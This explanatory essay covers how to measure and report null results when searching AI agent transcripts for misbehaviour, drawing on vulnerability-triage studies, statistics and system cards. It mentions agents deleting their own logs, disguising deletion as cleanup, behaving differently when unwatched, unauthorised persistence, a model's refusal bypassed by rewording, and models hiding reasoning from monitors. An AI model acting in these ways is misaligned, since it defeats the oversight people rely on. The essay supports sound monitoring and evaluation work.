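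A detector can score high on planted positives by flagging almost everything. *EngTrace* (2025) controls for this by pairing each of 120 planted defects in engineering solutions with an untouched copy of the same step. A judge gets credit only if it flags the planted version and does not flag the untouched copy. The four judges correctly labelled as errors at most about a third of the 60 defects that misstated a rule or formula. The researcher can apply the same control by also running her judge on the original of every transcript she alters.

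### How planted cases differ from real ones

Planted cases are useful only if they are about as hard to detect as real ones, and they are often easier. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two on 42 computer hardware designs. Each design had a correct version, a version with a real bug written by a language model, and a version with one small artificial change. Twelve models reviewed the code without running it and missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests this is because a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one is part of code that its author meant to look right.

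The gap may be larger in ordinary writing. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested how well models locate factual errors. The best score for identifying the wrong words was 52% on artificial errors. On 147 real errors from published corrections, GPT-5.4 scored 16.9%. The paper suggests that finding real errors often takes background knowledge, which the artificial word changes did not test.

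The person who plants the test cases also controls how hard they are. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models checked legal citations that the researchers had corrupted. The models caught nearly all the easy cases, but only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest ones in one collection, where the citation named the right case but the wrong passage. Someone who planted only easy errors would have concluded that the models were reliable. Planted cases can also be harder than real ones, which would make a good detector look poor.

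Test cases that look realistic may still cover too few types. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) had a language model write programs with the kinds of mistakes students make. People took 84% of them for real student work, but about two thirds of the model's mistakes were faulty conditions or boundary errors, while real students made a wider and messier range. Parekh and colleagues' test had a similar problem. Of its 60 absurd phrases, 37 were "dolphin choir", so a model that found the phrase once could look for it again.

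Most people plant errors by adding or changing something, so their tests may not show whether a detector notices that something is missing. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper.

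*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers, and suggests that its counts of real mistakes are conservative. That is reasonable if only missed mistakes are considered, but dividing the counts by 0.60 to estimate the true total would assume that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. About 17% of the checker's flags on real papers were false, which inflates the counts.

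Each planted case is also worth checking to make sure it contains the target. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly buggy designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models had appeared to miss. In the researcher's test, a deletion command with a misspelled file name would delete nothing, and the judge would be right not to flag it.

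The researcher should therefore plant several kinds of deletion and report the results for each. In some, the agent can remove a log with a direct command. In others, it can move the log to a temporary folder and clear the folder later, or the log can be missing from a later directory listing. She can base these cases on commands her agents use, and ask someone who didn't write the judge's prompt to create them, so that they don't just match the prompt's examples.

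### A log entry for an empty search

A record of these checks lets another person repeat the search. Here is what the researcher might write, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent deliberately delete logs of its own actions? Full prompts saved with this entry |
| Material | 1,000 transcripts, with a checksum for each file |
| Not covered | 40 runs with no saved transcript, reason unknown |
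| Detector | Exact model version, settings and date of the search |
| Input check | Judge returned the correct end code for all 1,000 transcripts |
| Failed requests | 4, all completed on the second attempt |
| Vocabulary check | Keyword search for removal commands found routine cleanup in 310 transcripts |
| Known-empty controls | 2 of 100 flagged |
| Planted direct deletions | 48 of 50 flagged |
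| Planted deletions through a temporary folder | 26 of 30 flagged |
| Planted logs missing from a later listing | 6 of 20 flagged |
| Answers | 980 "no", 20 "yes", 0 "cannot tell" |
| Review of flags | Researcher read all 20 and found no log deletion |
| Raw replies | Saved with an identifier for each request |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The code changes if the file changes, so another person can use it to confirm that they have the same transcripts.

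The three rows for planted deletions are more useful than the combined figure of 80 out of 100. They show that the search would probably have caught an agent that removed a log directly, but offers little evidence about logs that disappeared without a visible command.

Someone who repeats the search should run the planted transcripts first. If the provider has changed the model and it now flags only 10 of the 50 direct deletions, a second empty result would add little support to the first. If the planted results are similar but the new search finds a real deletion, the checksums and saved prompts help show whether the material or the request has changed.

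Searches of live databases are harder to repeat because the contents can change between requests. Li and colleagues sent one query twice and got 3,216,043 records, then 3,216,042. They published an identifier for every request so that others could retrieve the original response. If a service doesn't offer such identifiers, the researcher should save every response in full, including empty ones.

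## Reviewing and summarising findings without keeping the dismissed ones

Even when a search has worked, someone has to review what it flagged and summarise the results. The summary can still leave readers with a faint impression of a finding that the reviewer dismissed.

Security teams now receive more suspected bugs from language models than they can easily check. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company ran several models on its own code, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which it used on more than fifty repositories. Its engineers concluded that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Findings hedged with words such as "possibly" or "could in theory" vastly outnumbered the solid ones. Cloudflare considers this bias reasonable for exploring code but "ruinous" for a triage queue, where people must sort real findings from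 false ones.

### Reporting too much, then filtering

Cloudflare tunes its system's first search to over-report so that it misses fewer real bugs, and removes false findings later. About fifty agents search at once, each looking for one type of attack in one part of the code. A separate agent then re-reads the code behind each finding and tries to disprove it. For bugs in shared code, another agent checks whether an attacker could reach the bug from outside.

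The reviewing agent has a different prompt, runs on a different model and can't add findings of its own. If it could, it would be under the same pressure to produce something as the earlier agents. Because it can only keep or reject the findings it receives, it can do its job perfectly and still reject them all. Cloudflare reports that using a separate reviewer works far better than telling a single agent to be careful. However, the reviewer can't recover a bug that the first agents missed, so those agents need to over-report.

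The researcher looking for log deletion could use the same design. Suppose her first judge flags 95% of transcripts with a deletion and 20% of those without. A reviewer then keeps 95% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones. Together they catch about 90% of deletions and wrongly flag 2% of clean transcripts. Her original judge also wrongly flagged 2%, but caught only 80% of deletions. This assumes that the reviewer isn't especially likely to make mistakes on the transcripts the first judge got wrong. If both mistake the same routine cleanup for log deletion, the reviewer will keep many more false findings.

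Cloudflare also values a working demonstration, a small program that triggers the suspected bug. Mythos Preview can write one, run it and try again if it fails. Running the program shows whether the bug occurs, so the finding doesn't need a hedge such as "could in theory".

A missing demonstration doesn't prove that a finding is false. In one case, Mythos Preview confirmed several serious memory bugs and then refused to write the code to exploit them, although it gave a different answer when someone reworded the request. A filter that rejected every finding without a demonstration would have discarded those bugs. Such findings belong with the undecided ones until someone tests them another way.

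Cloudflare found Mythos Preview less noisy than other models, with fewer hedged findings and clearer steps for reproducing a bug. But Cloudflare doesn't disclose what share of findings the reviewer rejected, how many of those were real bugs, or how many false findings got through. Its account usefully describes what experienced engineers chose to build, but doesn't show how well the filter works.

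### How much noise there is to remove

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing numbers for other systems. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first test used 265 known vulnerabilities. In the second, the agents searched 24 current open-source projects, or parts of them, for one type of flaw in each.

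| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Known C and C++ flaws found | 66 of 110 | 65 of 110 |
| Known Java flaws found | 99 of 155 | 127 of 155 |
| False warnings in current C and C++ projects | 2 of 22 | 40 of 54 |
| False warnings in current Java projects | 7 of 22 | 63 of 77 |

Claude Code's extra warnings came with more real flaws found in Java, but not in C and C++, so a system that over-reports doesn't necessarily miss fewer flaws. The researchers attribute the false warnings to Claude Code's tendency to report suspicious code before checking whether the flaw can occur.

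The two agents also differed in how readily they reported nothing. Codex gave no warnings for six of the 24 projects. Claude Code gave 30 warnings for the same six, and the study labelled all 30 false. Cloudflare's remark that models always find something is therefore too broad for Codex, at least with this model and these prompts.

Codex also did the labelling, which may have favoured its own empty results. People checked 621 labels across all the tools and found 94% correct, so the large gap between the agents is probably real. But nobody knows how many flaws the 24 projects contain, so some of the six null results could be misses.

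Specialised detectors built on language models did worse than either agent, with 81% to 100% of their sampled warnings false. Most of the traditional scanners, which use no language model, also did worse than either agent. The false-warning rates for the traditional scanners ranged from 77% to 100%.

### When all the reviewers agree and are wrong

Asking several reviewers to check a finding and trusting them when they agree can fail badly, as *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) shows. Over 31 days, Agarwal used agents to look for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. In one campaign, more than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and endorsed a flaw that did not exist. Ten of them were assigned specifically to review the flaw, and all ten confirmed it.

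The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, a flaw in which software reveals whether an encrypted message's padding, the filler added before encryption, is valid. An attacker can gradually work out the message's contents by sending many altered versions and watching how the software responds.

An agent that hadn't taken part in the discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have seen no difference between them. The other agents had all assumed that valid padding meant the software had recovered the real key, but that is true only of the original message. An altered message with valid padding produces a wrong key, which fails a later check and looks the same from outside as invalid padding.

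The ten endorsements were little better evidence than one because they relied on the same assumption. The reviewers were copies of one model, with the same training, reading the same code, so their mistakes weren't independent. If their mistakes had been independent, and each reviewer had a 20% chance of wrongly accepting the flaw, all ten would have accepted it about once in ten million times. Agarwal cites a finding by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) that even different language models agree about 60% of the time when both are wrong.

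Ordinary software can repeat one mistake on a larger scale. In tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues, the traditional scanner CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about a single multimedia project, and 4,827 of them came from one convention in the project's code that made a certain safety check unnecessary. Someone who saw only the total might think that at least one of the warnings must be serious. Grouping the warnings by cause would have let a reviewer dismiss most of them with one decision.

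After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal required a test before disclosing any suspected security flaw. The final version of his method has four stages:

1. One agent argues that the defect is real, and two argue that it isn't. The two opponents see only the claim, not the first agent's reasoning.
2. More agents repeat the argument, with different amounts of background information.
3. An agent tests the claim by running code.
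4. A model from a different developer criticises what is left.

The agents rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. On two projects where Agarwal applied the settled method from the start, they rejected 25 of 30. These figures show how strict the filter was but not how accurate, and he didn't measure how many real defects it threw out.

The review rejected at least one real bug. It was in lcms2, a colour-management library, and reviewers rejected it unanimously because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 MB. Another agent, assigned to look for ways to make the bug matter, found that 4.8 KB was enough. The bug is now a publicly recorded vulnerability. Unanimous rejection can therefore be as unreliable as unanimous approval, and for the same reason.

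Tests can also mislead when they measure their own effects rather than the target's behaviour. In another campaign, a demonstration appeared to confirm a leak in an encryption library, but it had detected a value it had computed itself.

Agarwal worked alone, developed the method as he went and never removed the stages one at a time to see what each contributed. His results are much stronger evidence for the need for testing than for this particular sequence of stages.

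The researcher can test only part of a log-deletion finding. She can rerun the flagged command in a copy of the agent's workspace and see which files disappear. If no log disappears, she can reject the finding however many judges endorsed it, as long as the copy matches the original. If one does disappear, she still has to decide whether the agent meant to delete it. She should also send her planted deletions through the reviewer, to find out how many real cases it would reject.

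### What it costs the people who receive the findings

Someone who sends out unfiltered findings passes the work of checking them to the recipient. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, used to run a bug bounty, which paid for reports of security flaws. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that so many junk submissions arrived during 2025 and early 2026 that the project shut the bounty down. LWN, a news site about open-source software, quotes his three reasons as "mind-numbing AI slop", worse reports from people, and reporters who seemed keener to find fault than to help.

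The slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) include a junk report that named a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened, with made-up output from a debugging tool. Stenberg says assessing a report takes hours to days, while generating one is easy.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the invented reports had almost disappeared by spring 2026. The workload still grew. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day on average, four to five times the 2024 rate. His weekly report of October 24, 2026 put the rate at about ten a day for part of October. curl's disclosure policy now rules out all rewards, so money from curl can't explain the increase.

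Most of these later reports describe something real, but often it isn't a vulnerability. *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, said that in spring 2026, 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and another 30% were less serious bugs.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a Mythos-based report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one. Of the other four, three were documented behaviours and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model was much more reliable at identifying bugs than at judging whether they were security problems.

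The pattern was stronger in November, when Anthropic's scanning service sent curl an email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg still considers the reports high-quality, since 41 of the 45 identified something to fix. The team had also recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

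For someone searching for vulnerabilities, though, 40 of the 45 were false findings. A reviewer who asks only whether a finding is real will accept the 36 bugs. Cloudflare separately asks whether an attacker can reach the bug, which would probably rule out some of them. The equivalent mistake in the researcher's search is to confirm that an agent deleted files without checking whether they were logs.

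curl's own labels keep the question open until someone answers it. Every reported vulnerability starts with the label "ASSESS". After review, the team gives it a severity or changes the label to "NONE", meaning that there is no vulnerability. A reader can therefore tell a rejected finding from one that is still waiting.

### How a rejected finding returns in a summary

Neither Cloudflare nor Agarwal measured how often a rejected finding reappears when a model summarises the results. The following invented example shows how it could happen.

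Suppose the researcher divides her 1,000 transcripts among ten judges, and each writes a report on 100 of them. Nine reports contain only the word "none". In the tenth, the judge writes 60 words about transcript 268, saying that the agent "possibly" deleted its logs when it cleared a folder. A reviewer checks the folder, sees that it held only build files and rejects the finding. A language model then summarises the ten reports and the reviewer's note.

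| Step | Text | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth judge | "The agent possibly deleted its logs in transcript 268." | A guess about one transcript |
| Reviewer | "Rejected. The folder held only build files." | The guess was wrong |
| Summary | "Most batches were clean, but there were some signs of log deletion." | The guess is back, without its transcript number |
| Headline | "Some signs of log deletion" | The clean batches have gone |

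The summary is easy to produce without inventing anything. The tenth report contains 60 of the ten reports' 69 words, so it can dominate the summary. Length is a poor guide to importance here. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are too long even when the problem is simple.

The judge wrote "possibly" before the reviewer settled the question, so a summary that keeps the word makes the question look as if it is still open. "Some signs" is worse because it turns one rejected guess into several pieces of evidence. Without the transcript number, a reader also can't look up the review.

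Summarising the summaries can make the error larger. If five teams each reject one finding of log deletion but still mention "some signs" of it in their summaries, a manager's digest could accurately combine them as "five teams found signs of log deletion", even though no cases were confirmed.

Some systems automatically summarise the earlier part of a session when an agent's working memory fills up. Cloudflare warns that this can discard findings that would have mattered. It could presumably discard rejections too, and an agent that had lost the reviewer's note might report the same folder again.

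### Rules for the summariser

The counts should come first, and a program should calculate them from the reviewed records. For the ten reports, the summary would begin like this:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 10 |
| Reports with no finding | 9 |
| Findings sent for review | 1 |
| Confirmed | 0 |
| Rejected | 1 |
| Undecided | 0 |

The last three numbers must add up to the number of findings sent for review, and the program can block the summary if they don't. A reader who sees "Confirmed: 0" first is less likely to be misled by the prose below it. Similarly, in Cloudflare's last stage, an agent writes its report to a fixed schema so that others can query the results as data.

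Rejected findings should be kept in a separate list, with the reason for each rejection. In this case the entry would read "Transcript 268: rejected, folder held only build files". Deleting a rejected finding would make a wrong rejection impossible to correct, and the lcms2 bug shows that wrong rejections happen. The summary can be written without this list. Giving the model that writes it only the confirmed and undecided findings keeps it from repeating a rejected one as a possibility.

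When nothing is confirmed or undecided, the program should insert a fixed sentence, such as "Reviewers confirmed no log deletion in the findings from these 1,000 transcripts." That way, no model has to fill a paragraph about zero findings. The program should use the fixed sentence only if every part of the search finished. If two findings are undecided, a different fixed sentence should give that number and point to the two transcripts. (How much a reader may conclude from the zero depends on the sensitivity and coverage of the search.)

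When there are confirmed findings, each claim in the prose should cite its transcript number. A program can then check that the transcript is on the confirmed or undecided list. "Some signs of log deletion" would fail this check because it cites no transcript.

The Mythos report on curl gave a good example of a plainly stated null result: "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found." It also listed the parts of the code reviewed and explained that the reviewer had checked every candidate against the source before recording it. A clear statement can still be wrong. In October 2026, curl fixed a serious memory-safety flaw in its handling of HTTP/2, a web protocol the report had listed as covered. If the flaw was already there during the spring review, the review missed it.

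The researcher can test her summariser before she relies on it. She gives it the ten reports twenty times and counts how many summaries suggest that logs were deleted. Then she changes the reviewer's verdict on transcript 268 to "confirmed" and runs the summariser twenty more times to check that it also reports real findings.

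## Stating how much a null result rules out

The statement "Reviewers confirmed no log deletion in the findings from these 1,000 transcripts" is accurate, but it leaves open how often the agent might delete its logs. If the researcher knows how many transcripts she searched and what share of real cases her judge would catch, she can put an upper limit on that rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent deletes its logs in a share p of its runs, and the researcher draws n runs at random. The chance that one run is clean is 1 - p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

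(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3. For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) stated it for series of more than 30 patients and urged surgeons to remember it when reading about operations with no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can claim a death rate below about 3%, but not a rate of zero. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) applies the rule to proofreading. If you find no typos in 20 pages, up to 15% of pages could still have one. After 200 pages without a typo, the limit is 1.5%.

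The basic rule assumes that the search misses nothing. A judge finds a deletion only if there is one and the judge catches it, which happens in a share p × sensitivity of runs. Putting that product in place of p gives

p ≈ 3/(n × sensitivity)

| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 1,000 transcripts with no confirmed case |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.375% |
| 0.20 | 1.5% |
| 0 | None |

The researcher's judge flagged 20 transcripts, but she read them all and found no deletion, so her count of confirmed cases is zero. If she hadn't read them, she would first have to correct for false positives.

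The last row applies to the food-and-drink ordering agent's gate, which missed every defect in a batch of 100 conversations. Zhang and colleagues point out that zeros from a gate like this put no limit on the true defect rate. The basic rule's 3% is an upper limit only on how often the gate reports a failure.

Epidemiologists make the same adjustment. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the protocol for a coronavirus survey in England, assumed that self-administered tests would catch 65% of infections. If 317 tests in an area were all negative, the survey could exclude a prevalence above 1.7%, and 476 negative tests would lower the limit to 1.2%. The formula above gives 1.5% and 1.0%. The protocol's figures are closer to the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which uses about 3.7 instead of the 3 in the formula.

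The researcher should also calculate a separate bound for each kind of deletion she planted. Her judge caught 48 of 50 direct deletions, which gives a bound of 0.31%. It caught only six of 20 cases in which a log was missing from a later directory listing, which gives a bound of 1%. With only 20 cases, this 30% sensitivity is a rough estimate. Its 95% interval extends down to 12%, which would raise the bound to 2.5%.

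These bounds apply to the agent's runs in general, of which the 1,000 are a sample. If she only wants to know about these 1,000 transcripts, she can set tighter bounds. At a sensitivity of 0.80, the judge would have a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of missing both deletions if two transcripts contained one, so she can be 95% confident that at most one does. At a sensitivity of 0.20, she can be 95% confident only that at most 13 do.

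### Choosing the bound before the search

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that proving with certainty that a herd or region is free of a disease would require testing every animal at once with a perfect test. Veterinary scientists instead choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection they want to be able to rule out, and work out how many animals to test.

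Before she starts, the researcher can solve the formula for the number of transcripts she needs. To rule out log deletion in 0.1% or more of runs using a search with a sensitivity of 0.80, she needs 3/(0.001 × 0.80) = 3,750 transcripts with no confirmed case. If she can't get that many, her search can't support the claim.

*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method for tests that also give false positives. The method sets a cut-off, and if the number of animals that test positive doesn't exceed it, the scientists can still be 95% confident that the prevalence is below the design level. The method would suit a search whose flags nobody is allowed to read.

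### When the bound is too low

The rule assumes the runs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 transcripts come from 50 tasks, each run 20 times, and the agent behaves much the same whenever it repeats a task. The researcher then has closer to 50 independent observations than 1,000. Even with a perfect judge, she could say only that the agent deletes its logs on fewer than about 3/50, or 6%, of tasks of this kind. Behaviour can depend this strongly on the task. In Reflection AI's audit of Beam, all the unauthorised persistence came from one of the three scenarios.

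*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a way of evaluating AI systems, reports a check for false positives in which none of 20 components produced a false signal. This gives an exact upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Counting the components separately under different conditions gave 54 clean results and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper uses the more cautious 13.9% for its main claim and treats the 5.4% as descriptive. It also states that the result isn't a guarantee for other kinds of component.

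The bound also requires that the runs searched be a random sample of the runs the claim is about. The researcher has no transcripts for 40 of the agent's 1,040 runs. If the agent deleted its logs in all 40, the true share of runs with deleted logs would be 3.8%, ten times her bound.

The hardest assumption to check is that the judge catches real deletions as often as planted ones. If an agent disguises deletion as routine cleanup, the judge would catch fewer real deletions, but its score on the planted ones would stay the same. An agent that deletes logs only when it believes nobody is watching might not delete any in the sample, in which case even a perfect judge would find nothing. More transcripts of the same kind would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

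Some statisticians object that the rule can be too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and recommends combining the data with what people already know about the event. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism builds up when someone combines several bounds. For example, suppose the researcher searched the same 1,000 transcripts for ten behaviours, using a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 for each, and found none. Adding the ten bounds of 0.375% would give 3.75%, but the judge has in effect searched for "any of the ten", so the bound for all ten together is 0.375%.

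Prior knowledge helps less when nobody has data on the behaviour, as with a new agent. The researcher can report the bound and let readers combine it with their own expectations.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Sometimes the question is about one case, such as whether the agent deleted its logs in one particular run. The researcher then needs a probability, and Bayes' rule gives it. If she thought before the search that the chance of a deletion was b, then after a "no" from the judge it is

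b × (1 - sensitivity) / [b × (1 - sensitivity) + (1 - b) × specificity]

If a search with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 finds nothing, the probability that its target is present falls from 50% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.98), or about 17%. With a sensitivity of 0.20, it falls only to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.98), or about 45%.

| Chance of a deletion before the search | After "no", sensitivity 0.80 | After "no", sensitivity 0.20 |
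|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 17% | 45% |
| 90% | 65% | 88% |

An empty result is evidence of absence whenever the judge is more likely to answer "no" to a clean transcript than to one with a deletion. Both judges in the table meet this condition, but only the first provides much evidence. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.02 and a specificity of 0.98 would answer "no" 98% of the time in both cases, so its answer would provide no evidence. If there was strong reason to suspect a deletion, one can still be more likely than not after a good search finds nothing, as in the bottom row.

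If the target is as likely to be present as absent before searching, two independent searches that each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and find nothing would reduce the probability that it is present to about 4%. Running the same judge twice would reduce it less, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to safety tests in which a model gives no harmful answers. Kaur compares two possibilities, that the model has a certain rate of harmful answers or that it has half that rate. Here is how far 520 clean answers would shift someone who started at even odds:

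| Higher rate under consideration | Chance of the higher rate after 520 clean answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 44% |
| 0.001% | 49.9% |

A tester needs 458 clean answers to make the odds of the higher rate ten times lower if that rate is 1%, and about 460,000 if it is 0.001%. A clean result from a benchmark of ordinary size is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur's calculation assumes the answers are roughly independent.

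Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, but the paper's main example is misleading. A model with a 1% rate of harmful answers should produce about five in 520 prompts, so a single failure and a clean result both favour the lower rate, and the clean result favours it more strongly.

### Sampling what a legal review discards

Lawyers need to know what a search has missed, because in many lawsuits each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds. A program or a team of reviewers sorts a large collection into documents that look relevant and documents that don't. To check the second pile, they use an elusion test:

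1. Finish the search and set aside everything marked as not relevant.
2. Draw a random sample from that discarded set.
3. Have a person read the sample, preferably without knowing how the search classified it.
4. Multiply the share of relevant documents in the sample, called elusion, by the size of the discarded set to estimate how many the search missed.

Suppose a search finds 8,000 relevant documents and discards 90,000. A reviewer reads 1,500 of the discarded documents and finds 15 that are relevant. Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is therefore about 1%, so the search missed about 900 relevant documents. It found 8,000 of about 8,900, or 90%.

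If the reviewer finds no relevant documents in the sample of 1,500, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which is 180 missed documents. That is a small loss if the search found 8,000, but if it found only 100, it could have missed more than it found. A poor search can therefore have a low elusion rate when relevant documents are rare.

A 1985 study by Blair and Maron of about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit is the best-known warning about guessing instead of sampling. The lawyers believed their searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Samples from the documents the searches had not retrieved showed that the true figure was about 20%.

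The researcher can run an elusion test on the 980 transcripts her judge didn't flag. If she reads 100 at random and finds no deletion, the bound is 3%, much weaker than her 0.375%, which she would have to read about 800 to match. Reading 100 is still worthwhile because they show the agent's real behaviour, so the bound doesn't depend on how realistic the planted cases are.

### Systematic reviews with no eligible studies

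A systematic review collects all the studies that answer a question, such as whether a treatment works, under rules that the reviewers set in advance. Sometimes no study meets the rules, and the result is an "empty review". In *Empty Reviews* (2012), Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues counted 376 empty reviews, or 8.7% of the active reviews in the Cochrane Database, a leading collection of medical reviews.

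The procedure lets readers check the empty result. The reviewers write down which kinds of patient, treatment and study will count, then search several databases and record the search terms and dates. Two people usually screen the results separately. The final review gives the number of records at each stage and lists the studies that nearly qualified, with the reason for excluding each one.

The list of excluded studies helps a reader judge whether the topic is unstudied or the inclusion rules were too strict. If the reviewers excluded 40 studies of a treatment because none was a randomised trial, there is evidence about the treatment, but not the kind they wanted. If an empty review excluded no studies, its search terms need a closer look, because nothing in the review shows that the search could find research on the topic.

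An empty review, which finds no eligible trials, gives no reason to think that the treatment fails. Trials that found no benefit might give such a reason, if they were large enough to detect a benefit. Summarizing both as "no evidence of benefit" hides this difference.

The researcher's null result also covers only the deletions that her definition counts, so she should keep a list of near misses, such as an agent that stopped recording its actions without deleting anything.

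### Four wordings of one null

The researcher could describe her result in any of these ways:

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Log deletion does not exist in this agent." | It covers runs that nobody searched and deletions that the judge would miss |
| "There is no evidence of log deletion." | It would be equally true if nobody had looked |
| "A search of 1,000 transcripts found no log deletion." | The reader can't tell whether the search would have found any |
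| "A judge read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts for deliberate deletion of the agent's own logs. A person checked all 20 flags and confirmed none. The judge caught 80% of planted deletions. If it catches real ones as often and the runs are independent, the rate is below 0.4%, with 95% confidence. Another 40 runs left no transcript." | It is long |

The last wording gives the target, material, method, sensitivity and bound. If there is room for only one sentence, she can keep the most important part by writing "The search found no log deletion and could have missed a rate of up to 0.4%." She should still make the full version easy to find.

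The essay *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* shows how wording can hide the gaps in a search. An agent told its user that an event "never happened", but one of its queries had a faulty filter, and another returned so much output that it went to a file the agent never opened. The agent had run a control query to check that the tool worked, but the control didn't use the faulty filter. An accurate report would have been "One query returned no messages, and I haven't read the results of another", which nobody would have taken as proof that the event never happened.

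The essay recommends claiming only what the search covered, for example "No matching record in this channel between March 3 and March 10". A complete search of a small, known set can support a firm "no" for that set.

Language models often can't tell when failing to find something justifies answering "no". In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) gave three models evidence in which the item in question never appeared, and varied only whether the evidence covered the whole question. For example, a complete list of a conference's papers can show that no title contains a certain phrase, but the top 20 results of a keyword search or a complete list of only the main-track papers can't.

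With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B gave a firm "no" from inadequate evidence 37% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 41% of the time, and Gemma-4-12B 76%. Explaining the rule and telling the models to default to "unknown" reduced these rates to 13%, 12% and 31%. But it also made the models more reluctant to say "no" when the evidence was complete. Qwen's rate of unjustified "unknown" answers rose from 22% to 31%, and Haiku's from 12% to 22%. These are fairly small models, and the evidence was synthetic, though a second test with real conference listings and drug labels produced similar mistakes.

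It is safer to decide in advance which empty results count as a "no". *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes writing these rules into an agent's specification, based on how much each source covers, so that the agent never reports a database timeout as "zero capacity". *GroundEval* (2026) tests a similar habit with questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" passes only if it also looked in the places where the report should be.

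### Null claims in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Their summaries often include null results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states in its executive summary that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Alignment here means whether a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend. Because the claim covers only "new" properties, the model could share every known problem of earlier models. Which properties count as "concerning" depends on Anthropic's judgment. A reader can infer that the assessment gave Anthropic no new cause for alarm, but can't get an upper limit on any behaviour from this sentence.

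Such a judgment can also change without a new model. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to "increased uncertainty" after incidents came to light in cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) draws a more specific conclusion from a null result. Its safety overview says that OpenAI has "not seen evidence" of the model hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI takes this to indicate that the model's ability to evade monitoring "may largely be bounded" to tasks that need little reasoning. The idea is that a model has to write out its reasoning to do harder tasks, and a monitor can read what it writes.

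This inference holds only if the search would probably have found hidden reasoning, which is by definition hard to see. The overview doesn't report how often the search detects it. It does report that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. If OpenAI's methods would catch hidden reasoning only 20% of the time, finding none would barely lower the odds that it was there. A reader can reasonably conclude that hidden reasoning wasn't obvious, but the null result alone is weak evidence of a limit on what Astra can conceal. OpenAI could strengthen that evidence by training a model to hide its reasoning and reporting how often the same methods expose it.

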